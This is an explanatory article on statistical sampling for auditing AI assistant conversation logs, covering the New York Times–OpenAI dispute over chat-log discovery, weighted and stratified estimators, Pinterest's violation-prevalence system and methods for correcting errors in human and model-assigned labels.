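The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York, partly over how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The two sides decided to estimate this from a sample of conversations. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

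The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business and API customers. OpenAI called the sample random in a public post, but stated in a court filing that the publishers selected the conversations from a list of metadata. Both descriptions are correct if the publishers selected at random, but neither document gives the inclusion probabilities.

In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifiers removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

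OpenAI's privacy argument starts from the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations are relevant. More than 99.99% of the sample therefore belongs to people with no part in the dispute, some of whom had asked ChatGPT about their immigration status or for help with a letter to a partner. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006 AOL published 650,000 users' search queries without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of the users. OpenAI also cited a 2021 case in which a judge allowed a search of a weight-loss company's chat logs instead of full disclosure.

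Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises the courts' reasons for allowing access. Conversations that don't copy any articles can still bear on OpenAI's defence that its use was fair. Users had also given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the people who were secretly wiretapped in an earlier case that OpenAI relied on. Wang considered users' privacy interests sincere, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and a court order restricting use of the data protected them well enough. The publishers called the privacy objection a pretext in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

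The statistical argument for the full sample is fairly strong. If OpenAI chooses the search terms and runs the search, the publishers can't tell how many relevant conversations it missed, such as close paraphrases that share few words with an article. Checking requires reading some conversations that the search didn't match. The sample is large because relevant conversations are rare. At the publishers' estimated rates, 20 million conversations would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones, while a sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. But an auditor who needs only 3,000 conversations and can read them in a secure room intrudes on far fewer people, so the ruling doesn't settle how much access a safety audit should have.

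Removing identifiers caused a second dispute. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. The publishers said this version still hid some of their names and web domains, making it harder to search for their articles.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had misdescribed events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). On November 2 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the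 case without a trial, Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

In their request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages and so was likely to draw on their articles.

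If those numbers are right, the replacements restored the sample's size but not its coverage, because they came only from conversations that had survived. The lost conversations make up more than 8.5% of the sample, while the publishers expected at most 0.006% to be relevant. If every lost conversation was relevant, the true share could be over a thousand times their estimate. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about why conversations disappeared. Users choose which chats to delete and may well delete some kinds more often than others, whereas losses from a random hardware fault would do little harm. An auditor should count the lost conversations as missing and report the range with and without such an assumption.

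## Sampling some conversations more often than others

An auditor can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and still estimate the failure rate of the whole log, as long as the auditor knows every conversation's chance of selection and none is zero. If some conversations have no chance of selection, no formula can correct for their absence.

Sampling some conversations more often than others is useful because nearly all the labels in a uniform sample go to conversations that pass. If 1 in 1,000 of October's conversations is a failure, a simple random sample of 3,000 will contain about three failures. This count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 58% of the rate itself. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100 failures, and therefore about 100,000 labels.

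### Dividing by the chance of selection

Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of conversation i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the number of failures in the log adds up yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled conversations. A sampled failure that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection therefore counts as 100 failures.

To see why this is unbiased, let δᵢ be 1 if conversation i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then a sum over the whole log:

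Σ δᵢyᵢ/πᵢ.

Only δᵢ is random, and its expected value is πᵢ. Each term therefore has expected value πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, so the expected value of the sum is the true number of failures. The πᵢ cancel whether or not they are related to the outcomes. If every πᵢ is n/N, the estimate is N times the sample mean.

In the earlier log of five conversations, 3 and 5 are failures. Suppose a classifier flags 3 and 4 as suspicious. The auditor selects each conversation independently, with a 0.8 chance for those two and a 0.2 chance for the others. Conversation 3 then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 failures if it is selected, and conversation 5 counts as 1/0.2 = 5.

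| Failures in the sample | Chance | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| 3 only | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 5 only | 0.04 | 5 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |

The four estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 2. When the coin tosses are independent, the variance is the sum of 1/πᵢ − 1 over the failures in the log. Conversation 3 contributes 0.25 and conversation 5 contributes 4, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the failure that the classifier missed.

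The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* is the version for draws with replacement. On each of m draws, the auditor picks conversation i with probability pᵢ and records yᵢ/pᵢ. The estimate is the average of the m recorded values. Each recorded value has expectation Σ pᵢ(yᵢ/pᵢ), which is again the number of failures. Because the draws are independent, the auditor can calculate the standard error from the spread of the recorded values. The general variance formula for draws without replacement also depends on the probability that each pair of conversations is sampled together.

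Hansen and Hurwitz published their result in 1943, and Horvitz and Thompson published theirs in 1952. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) write in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the idea looks surprisingly simple in hindsight but supported the development of designs beyond simple random sampling within strata.

### Two strata and 3,000 labels

Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 of the 10 million conversations in the October log. Failures make up 20% of the flagged conversations and 0.02% of the rest. The log then contains 20,000 + 1,980 = 21,980 failures, a rate of 0.22%. A simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain between six and seven failures on average, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 0.086 percentage points.

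In *stratified sampling*, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each group, or *stratum*. Here the strata are the flagged and the unflagged conversations. The auditor multiplies each stratum's sample failure rate by the stratum's size and adds the results. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with one inclusion probability per stratum. Apart from a small correction for sampling without replacement, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

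(1/N²) Σ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ,

where stratum h has Nₕ conversations, nₕ of them in the sample, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a failure rate p, Sₕ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 in the flagged stratum and 0.014 in the other.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* how to find the best split one label at a time. An extra label in stratum h reduces that stratum's term in the sum by Nₕ²Sₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]. The auditor should put the next label in the stratum where this reduction is larger. The reductions are about equal when nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ. Statisticians call this split *Neyman allocation*, after the 1934 paper in which Neyman defended random sampling.

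In the example, NₕSₕ is 40,000 for the flagged conversations and about 140,000 for the rest. The flagged stratum therefore gets 40/180 of the 3,000 labels, or 667.

| Stratum | Conversations | Failures | Labels | Failures expected in the sample | Failures in the log per sampled failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 20,000 | 667 | 133 | 150 |
| Unflagged | 9,900,000 | 1,980 | 2,333 | 0.47 | 4,243 |

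The standard error falls from about 0.086 to 0.033 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 20,300 labels to match that. Most of the reduction comes from sampling the strata at different rates. If the auditor sampled both at the same rate, with 30 flagged conversations and 2,970 others, the standard error would be 0.077 percentage points.

Flagged conversations are 1,000 times as likely to fail as the others, but Neyman allocation samples them only 28 times as often, because the standard deviation of a rare outcome grows with the square root of its rate. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for minimising the variance at a fixed cost. For strata, the sampling rate should be proportional to the stratum's standard deviation, Sₕ, divided by the square root of the cost per label. If a flagged conversation takes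 four times as long to grade, the auditor should sample flagged conversations 14 times as often as the others, instead of 28.

Anyone who reads the results has to use the weights, because the sample would contain about 133 failures in 3,000 conversations, or 4.5%, which is 20 times the log's true failure rate.

### What a clean unflagged sample leaves open

The estimate is least reliable in the unflagged stratum, where the auditor expects to find an average of about half a failure per sample. About 63% of samples will contain no unflagged failures. For those samples, the usual formula estimates the stratum's variance as zero, and the auditor reports roughly 20,000 failures in the log, give or take 3,000.

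The exact bound is much less reassuring. If the auditor finds no failures in 2,333 unflagged conversations, the 95% upper bound is still about 12,700 failures among all 9.9 million. Suppose the unflagged failure rate were 0.1%, so that the log contained 29,900 failures in total. About one sample in ten would still contain no failures among its unflagged conversations, and in those cases the auditor would report between 17,000 and 23,000 failures.

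Finding a single unflagged failure has a large effect as well. It adds 4,243 to the estimate, as much as 28 flagged failures do.

To certify an upper limit on failures, the auditor can calculate an exact upper bound for each stratum, with a 2.5% chance of error on each, and add the bounds. If the sample contains 133 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, the bounds are about 23,200 and 15,600, for a total of 38,800 failures, or 0.39%. A simple random sample with seven failures would give 0.44%. Stratification here cuts the standard error by more than 60% but the certified limit by only about a tenth. It helps much more with estimating the failure rate than with ruling out failures that the classifier misses, some of which no score could predict.

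### Learning the failure rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the auditor doesn't know yet. The auditor can use the rates from last month's audit to decide how to split the sample before drawing it. If the rates have changed since then, the split will be less efficient, but the estimate won't be biased.

The auditor could instead label a small pilot sample from each stratum. In the example, there is a 99.8% chance that ten unflagged conversations would all pass. An auditor who used the resulting variance estimate of zero would assign every remaining label to the flagged 1% of the log.

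*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a failure and half a pass to each pilot count. A pilot of ten with no failures then gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, which is far above the true 0.02%. If the flagged pilot has two failures in ten, the flagged stratum gets about 69 of the 3,000 labels instead of 667. The standard error is then 0.055 percentage points, still well below the 0.086 of a simple random sample.

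Morikawa and colleagues measured how misleading small pilots can be by simulating a population of 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%. Splitting the labels equally among the strata gave a mean squared error 1.4 to 1.5 times that of an ideal allocation based on the true rates. A two-stage method that based its allocation on pilot estimates did up to 38 times worse than the ideal, and a method that used its current estimates to choose the stratum for each new label did up to 79 times worse. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Cai and Rafi, who showed that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split.

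Morikawa and colleagues' remedy is to allow for uncertainty about each stratum's variance. Before each new label, their method draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a probability distribution based on the labels so far. It then samples from the stratum where those variances imply the largest reduction. In the simulation, its mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. They also tested it on a classifier of online comments, with 2,000 labels. The ideal allocation gave 703 labels to the comments on which the classifier was least confident. Their method gave those comments 695, while the method that used its current estimates without allowing for uncertainty gave them 1,506.

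An allocation that is best for estimating the overall average can leave small or low-variance strata with very few labels. Morikawa and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum number of labels per stratum. For example, an auditor who cares about Welsh conversations should reserve labels for them even if those conversations barely affect the overall average.

Oversampling also helps much less when failures are common. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) tested it on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions, using a small model's uncertainty to define the strata. The mean squared error averaged about 84% of uniform sampling's, and an allocation based on the true variances did about as well. In the October example the corresponding figure is 15%, because the classifier concentrates rare failures in a small part of the log.

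### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest has used unequal sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of a day's views went to content that breaks a given policy. The units are *pins*, the images and videos that people post on the site. Each pin gets the weight

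wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν (sⱼ^γ + ε),

and its chance on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Cⱼ is the number of views that the pin received that day, and sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the draw favours popular and risky pins. Setting both to 0 gives every pin the same chance, and setting ν = 1 and γ = 0 samples in proportion to views. Pinterest uses ν = γ = 1, which multiplies views by risk.

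The floor ε is a small positive number that keeps every pin's chance of selection above zero, whatever score the safety models give it. New pins may not have a score yet, so the system gives them a substitute, such as the day's median, to keep them in the draw. In the paper's simulations, ε is one in a million. A floor that low still meets the condition for unbiasedness, but a violating pin with a very low score would get an enormous weight if it were drawn.

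The estimate is a ratio of two Hansen–Hurwitz sums, one for views of violating pins and one for all views. When ν = γ = 1, the view counts cancel and each sampled pin has a weight proportional to 1/(s + ε). A pin with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1.25 and one with a score of 0.2 gets about 5, as in the five-conversation example. The estimated rate is the total weight of the violating pins in the sample divided by the total weight of all sampled pins.

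Pinterest records billions of views a day on tens of millions of pins, so the software draws the sample in a single pass. For each pin, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/wⱼ. It keeps the m pins with the smallest results, so it only has to hold m pins in memory. This method samples without replacement, but according to the paper, sampling with replacement gives similar estimates in large populations.

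A language model labels the sampled pins, and the paper analyses how the model's errors distort the measured rate. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential but reports other figures for three policy areas.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Share of violations in the sample, relative to sampling by views alone | Typical smallest detectable change between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% of the rate |
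| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% of the rate |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% of the rate |

The same daily sample also provides rates by country, content age, and where on the site people saw the content. For each sampled pin, the system stores how many views came from each group, so analysts don't need a new sample for each question.

### Too much tilt, and a worse score

A sample with more violations doesn't always give a better estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 at a time. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as at γ = 0, where the risk score isn't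 used.

A few very large weights caused the error. At γ = 1, an item with a score of 0.2 is a quarter as likely to be drawn as an equally popular item with a score of 0.8. At γ = 4, it is 1/256 as likely to be drawn, so its weight is 256 times as large. In the simulation, the items with very low scores were almost all harmless, and a harmless item's weight counts only in the total that the estimator divides by. A sample that misses these items makes that total too small and the estimated rate too high, while a sample that includes one makes the rate too low. Over 500 simulated samples at γ = 4, the estimates averaged 7.5% too high, which the paper attributes to the instability of the ratio rather than to the sampling design.

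Pinterest monitors this risk with Kish's *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 items have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the effective sample size is 199²/10,099, or about 4. In the simulation, the effective sample size fell to around 1% of the number of labels at γ = 4. The measure is an imperfect guide because it ignores how the weights relate to the outcomes. At γ = 0, all the weights are equal and it is 100% of the number of labels. At γ = 1 it was only 43%, even though the interval was much narrower. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the number of violations in the sample, and advise using the smallest γ that yields enough of them.

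Risk scores can become less accurate as content changes. The researchers simulated this by making the scores of violating and harmless items overlap more. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 27% wider under moderate deterioration and 63% wider under severe deterioration. Even with severe deterioration, the interval was about 12% narrower than with no score.

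The bias stays negligible because the estimator divides by each conversation's actual chance of being drawn, which is known however well the score predicts violations. A worse score puts fewer violations in the sample, and violations with low scores get larger weights, so the estimates vary more from draw to draw. Bias would appear if the company recorded the wrong chances, for example by updating the scores between the draw and the calculation.

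In the October audit, even a useless classifier would do limited harm. If it had flagged 100,000 conversations at random and the auditor had still labeled 667 of them, the standard error would be 0.096 percentage points, compared with 0.086 for a simple random sample. The same loss of precision occurs when an auditor reuses the sample to check an unrelated rule. Flags for dangerous medical advice barely predict whether the assistant leaks email addresses, so the standard error for that rule would be about 12% larger than with a simple random sample.

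### Updating the chances as labels arrive

*Active statistical inference* combines unequal sampling with model-assisted estimation, which uses sampled labels to correct a classifier's predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, toss a weighted coin for each item and label it with probability π. An item with prediction f and true label y contributes

f + (y − f)ξ/π,

where ξ is 1 if the item gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. Since the expected value of ξ is π, the expected contribution is y, however poor the prediction.

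The best π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, so the auditor should label most often where the prediction is least reliable. The resulting sample differs from Pinterest's. If the classifier gives a conversation a very high probability of being a failure, and such predictions are usually right, the auditor gains little by reading it. In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès could use over 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate needed.

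The auditor can also retrain the classifier and adjust the chances during the audit, as long as the prediction and the chance for each conversation depend only on information collected before that conversation's coin toss. The conversation's expected contribution is then still y, whatever the earlier labels were, so the estimate for the log remains unbiased.

An overconfident classifier is the main danger. For yes-or-no labels, the ideal chance of sampling a conversation is proportional to the square root of the probability that the classifier is wrong, but in practice Zrnic and Candès use the probability itself. If one conversation has a 20% chance of a wrong prediction and another has a 0.02% chance, their rule samples the first 1,000 times as often as the second, while the ideal ratio is about 32. They soften the rule by mixing it with uniform sampling. For audits that update as they go,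 the default is an equal mix, so every conversation keeps at least half its uniform chance of being sampled. In the October audit, that minimum would be 1.5 in 10,000 and no weight could be more than twice the uniform weight, a much tighter limit than a floor of one in a million would give.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show that active sampling without enough protection can give a less precise estimate than uniform sampling. This happened when they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model that they had deliberately trained on little data. Their remedy is to estimate how the variance changes as the sampling rule moves from fully active to fully uniform, allow for errors in that estimate, and choose the best mix. If the variance estimates are good enough, the chosen mix is at least as precise as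 either extreme in large samples, and in the approval example it was more precise than both.

Separate coin tosses also make the sample size random, which is awkward for an auditor with a fixed budget. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, keep only samples of the intended size and adjust the coins' probabilities so that every item still has its intended chance of being selected. In large samples, the variance is never higher than with separate tosses, and it can be substantially lower when the predictions are poorly calibrated. They too warn that if the predictions are very bad, a simple random sample can be more precise than either method.

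The intervals in these three papers rely mainly on large-sample approximations, which are least reliable when the sample contains few failures or when a few of the weights are very large. An auditor who needs a guarantee should prefer exact bounds within strata, or the betting method that Shekhar and colleagues developed for weighted samples of financial transactions.

### Searching for failures

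Often a company just wants to find failures so that it can fix them. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest that developers look for logged runs that are unusually long or that contain repeated attempts or negative feedback, or use a classifier to flag likely failures. Each method misses some failures. A classifier, for instance, tends to flag the kinds of failure that it can already detect. They therefore recommend including some randomly chosen runs in every batch.

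A targeted search can find many failures, but it doesn't yield a failure rate. Suppose the auditor reads the 3,000 October conversations with the highest risk scores and finds 1,500 failures. The log then contains at least 1,500 failures, but the auditor can't tell how many of the other 9,997,000 conversations failed, because they had no chance of selection. The same would be true if the auditor found no failures among the 3,000. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes a similar point about audits that generate their own test inputs. If such an audit finds a group of inputs on which the system does badly, that group may be rarer in real use than the audit's threshold. If it finds no such group, one may still exist.

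Finding errors and estimating accuracy can conflict as aims even when the auditor knows every chance of selection. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model used to label film reviews as positive or negative. The designs that found the most errors were generally not the ones that estimated accuracy best. With 200 labels from a collection of 50,000 reviews, simple random sampling found about 22 errors, while a stratified design based on the model's confidence found 79. But simple random sampling was among the best designs for estimating the model's accuracy on that collection, and the stratified design was often significantly worse.

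Some methods only decide where to look next, so they can use a ranking instead of estimating a rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that haven't yet produced a failure by how much they deserve further testing, without first estimating each prompt's chance of failing.

An auditor can still use the results of a search in an estimate by adding a random sample of everything else. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 suspicious conversations, chosen by any method, and finds 400 failures. The auditor also draws 2,000 at random from the remaining 9,999,000. The 400 failures count once each because the auditor has read that whole group, while each failure in the random sample counts as about 5,000. If the random sample has no failures, the log contains at most about 15,000 failures with 95% confidence. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from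 the conversations outside the search.

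## The cost and error of labels

Random selection and larger samples don't correct the grader's errors. To estimate the true failure rate, the auditor also has to measure those errors, which requires more labels, and these are usually expensive.

### What a label costs

Suppose a pharmacist needs ten minutes to read a conversation and check each dose against the medicine's label. Grading 3,000 conversations takes 500 hours, or 1,500 if three pharmacists read each one.

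Pinterest now uses a language model for most of this labeling. Dobi and colleagues report that the model produces 1,000 labels for about 95% less than human review, and within 24 hours instead of days to weeks. The company now measures violations daily instead of monthly or quarterly. The model reads about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of policy instructions and 400 per image, and writes at most 100.

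Cheap labels from models are nearly as good as those of a single trained reviewer. On one policy, a majority vote of three model labels missed 5 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did, but wrongly flagged 2.7 points fewer of the harmless items. Individual models differed widely, with one catching 14 points fewer of the violations than the reviewer and another catching 4 points more. Three human reviewers voting together also did better than one, so a single reviewer's labels contain errors too.

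### How errors change the recorded rate

Let θ be the true failure rate. The grader's *sensitivity* r is the share of failures that it flags, and its *false positive rate* f is the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake. Flags on real failures make up rθ of the log, and false flags make up f(1 − θ). The recorded failure rate is therefore

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose 0.1% of October's 10 million conversations are failures, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 failures and 9,990 of the 9,990,000 good conversations. More than half of the recorded failures are false, and the recorded rate is 0.19%, almost double the true one. Even if the grader caught every failure, about half of the recorded failures would still be false.

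When failures are rare, false positives matter far more than missed failures, because there are many more good conversations to misjudge. Missing one failure in ten lowers the recorded rate by at most a tenth. This is why Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. When failures are common, missed failures matter more, and the same grader would understate any failure rate above about 1%.

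The adjustment is simpler when the grader flags nothing in the sample. If it flags none of 3,000 conversations, the exact bound implies that it would flag at most 9,979 in the whole log. If it catches at least 80% of failures, the log contains at most 9,979/0.8 ≈ 12,470 failures, and the certified limit on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.125%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

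θ = (recorded rate − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It doesn't work if r equals f, because a grader that flags good and bad conversations equally often provides no information about the failure rate.

Suppose a model grades a random sample of 100,000 October conversations and flags 2,000 of them, or 2.0%. Pharmacists then label a random 3,000 of the 100,000 without seeing which ones the model had flagged.

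| Pharmacists' verdict | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| No failure | 30 | 2,940 | 2,970 |

The estimated sensitivity is 24/30, or 80%, and the estimated false positive rate is 30/2,970, or 1.01%. The corrected failure rate is (2.0 − 1.01)/(80 − 1.01), or 1.25%.

If the auditor treated the two error rates as exact, the 95% interval would run from 1.14% to 1.36%. But they come from only 30 failures and 30 false alarms. Allowing for this, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

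[Var(recorded rate) + θ²Var(r) + (1 − θ)²Var(f)] / (r − f)².

The interval then runs from about 0.7% to 1.8%, nearly five times as wide. About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so running the model on more conversations would hardly narrow it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a refined version of this interval. In their simulations, the refined interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals from uncorrected labels almost never did, except at a few values of that rate.

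The corrected rate can be negative. If the model had flagged only 0.9% of conversations, less than its estimated false positive rate, the formula would give −0.14%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this often happens in COVID-19 antibody surveys.

For very rare failures, the correction may save no human work. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, humans must check about 100,000 good conversations to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. With that many human labels, the auditor could estimate a failure rate of 0.1% directly with about the same precision. Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the recorded rate, or when the gap between model and human labels could be mistaken for a real change.

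### Measuring the grader on the same traffic

Test sets often have a different mix of easy and hard cases than the log does. Suppose the company measures the model's false positive rate on a ready-made set with few borderline questions about doses, and gets 0.2% instead of 1.01%. The corrected failure rate is then 2.3% instead of 1.25%. A larger test set of the same kind would make this estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

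A test set with too many hard cases causes the opposite error. Pinterest's comparison of models and reviewers used items that policy experts had labelled. Since the model vote had a false positive rate 2.7 points below the reviewer's, the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If that rate held for all content and 0.1% of it violated policy, at least 96% of the reviewer's flags would be false. Presumably the set contains far more borderline items than ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates from a random part of each daily sample, using the same sampling weights as the main estimate.

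A grader's error rates can also change with the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' results, it appeared 33 points less accurate (95% interval: 19 to 49). An auditor who reuses September's error rates for a new version of the assistant runs the same risk.

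Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the validation set contains a different share of failures than the log does, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. An auditor could therefore add extra failures to the validation set to measure sensitivity more precisely. But if those failures came from user complaints, they would probably be the obvious ones, and the measured sensitivity would be too high.

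*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much can depend on a small validation set. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using 164 that had reference labels. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing the error rates 10,000 times, and states its assumption that the rates are the same for every pair.

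### Two-phase sampling and prediction-powered inference

The pharmacists' 3,000 labels can be used to correct the model's result as well as to measure its error rates. In *two-phase sampling*, the auditor has a cheap grader label a large sample and an expensive one label a random part of it. The auditor then uses the average difference between the two graders on the smaller sample to correct the cheap grader's result on the larger one.

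In the example, the model flagged 2.0% of the 100,000 conversations. The pharmacists found failures in 1.0% of the 3,000 conversations they read, and the model flagged 1.8% of those same conversations. The estimated failure rate is therefore 2.0 + (1.0 − 1.8) = 1.2%. This is an unbiased estimate of the rate the pharmacists would have found if they had read the whole log.

Machine-learning researchers call this *prediction-powered inference*, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator from survey sampling, which corrected a classifier in the earlier example of model-assisted estimation. The usual justification for prediction-powered inference is model-based, but an audit can rely on the random draw instead, as survey statisticians do.

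A more general version decides how far to trust the model:

human rate + λ × (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the small one).

The auditor can choose the number λ to minimise the variance. Mozer identifies this version with the *generalized regression estimator* used in survey statistics. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form, with λ = 1/(r − f).

| Method | λ | Estimated failure rate | Standard error, percentage points |
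|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' labels only | 0 | 1.00% | 0.18 |
| Tuned version | 0.44 | 1.09% | 0.15 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 1.20% | 0.20 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.27 | 1.25% | 0.26 |

For pass-or-fail labels, the tuned version amounts to measuring the failure rate separately among flagged and unflagged conversations, then applying each rate to the whole group. The pharmacists confirmed failures in 24 of the 54 flagged conversations they checked, or 44%, and found failures in 0.2% of the unflagged ones they checked. Applied to all 2,000 flagged and 98,000 unflagged conversations, these rates give about 1,090 failures, or 1.09%.

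The auditor can lower the standard error further, to about 0.10 points, by sending the pharmacists about 550 flagged and 2,450 unflagged conversations, which is close to Neyman allocation. Using the model to choose what humans read therefore reduces the error more than using it to adjust their totals afterwards.

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used this kind of design on company filings. A language model classified 26,279 passages about AI and found that 11.6% described AI already in use. Human labels for 1,000 passages, most of them from a stratified random sample, raised the estimate to 16.5%. Across all the passages, the model had wrongly included about 590 and missed about 1,890. Because Karasan had already used the model's predictions to define the strata, the predictions cancel out of the formula for the overall share, and the estimate equals the weighted average of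 the human labels.

A single correction for the whole log can mislead when the auditor compares groups. Suppose 1% of conversations fail in both English and Spanish, but the model records 1.5% in English and 0.5% in Spanish. If the human sample is half English and half Spanish, the model's errors average to zero, so the correction changes nothing and the rates still differ by one percentage point. Mozer shows that more labels don't reduce this bias. Correcting each group with its own human labels fixes the problem.

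### When a poor grader yields no gain

In the table, the difference estimator is less precise than the pharmacists' labels alone. It improves on human labels only if the human–model differences vary less than the human labels do. When failures are rare, this roughly requires the model to disagree with the humans on fewer conversations than there are failures. Here the model disagreed on 36 conversations, and there were 30 failures. The 2023 paper reports a similar case from a study of deforestation, where prediction-powered inference with a weak predictor needed 40 human labels to detect an effect that the classical method detected with 35.

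Choosing λ well avoids most of this loss. With a very large first sample, tuning λ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between human and model labels. In the example, ρ is about 0.59, so the 3,000 human labels give roughly the same precision as 4,500 human labels used alone. If the correlation were 0.2, they would give the precision of only about 3,125.

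The auditor has to estimate the best λ from the same scarce labels, though, which also adds error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data and n human labels, tuning λ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.02 for 3,000. Pass-or-fail labels need a separate calculation. The researchers also found that using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other removes the bias in the estimate.

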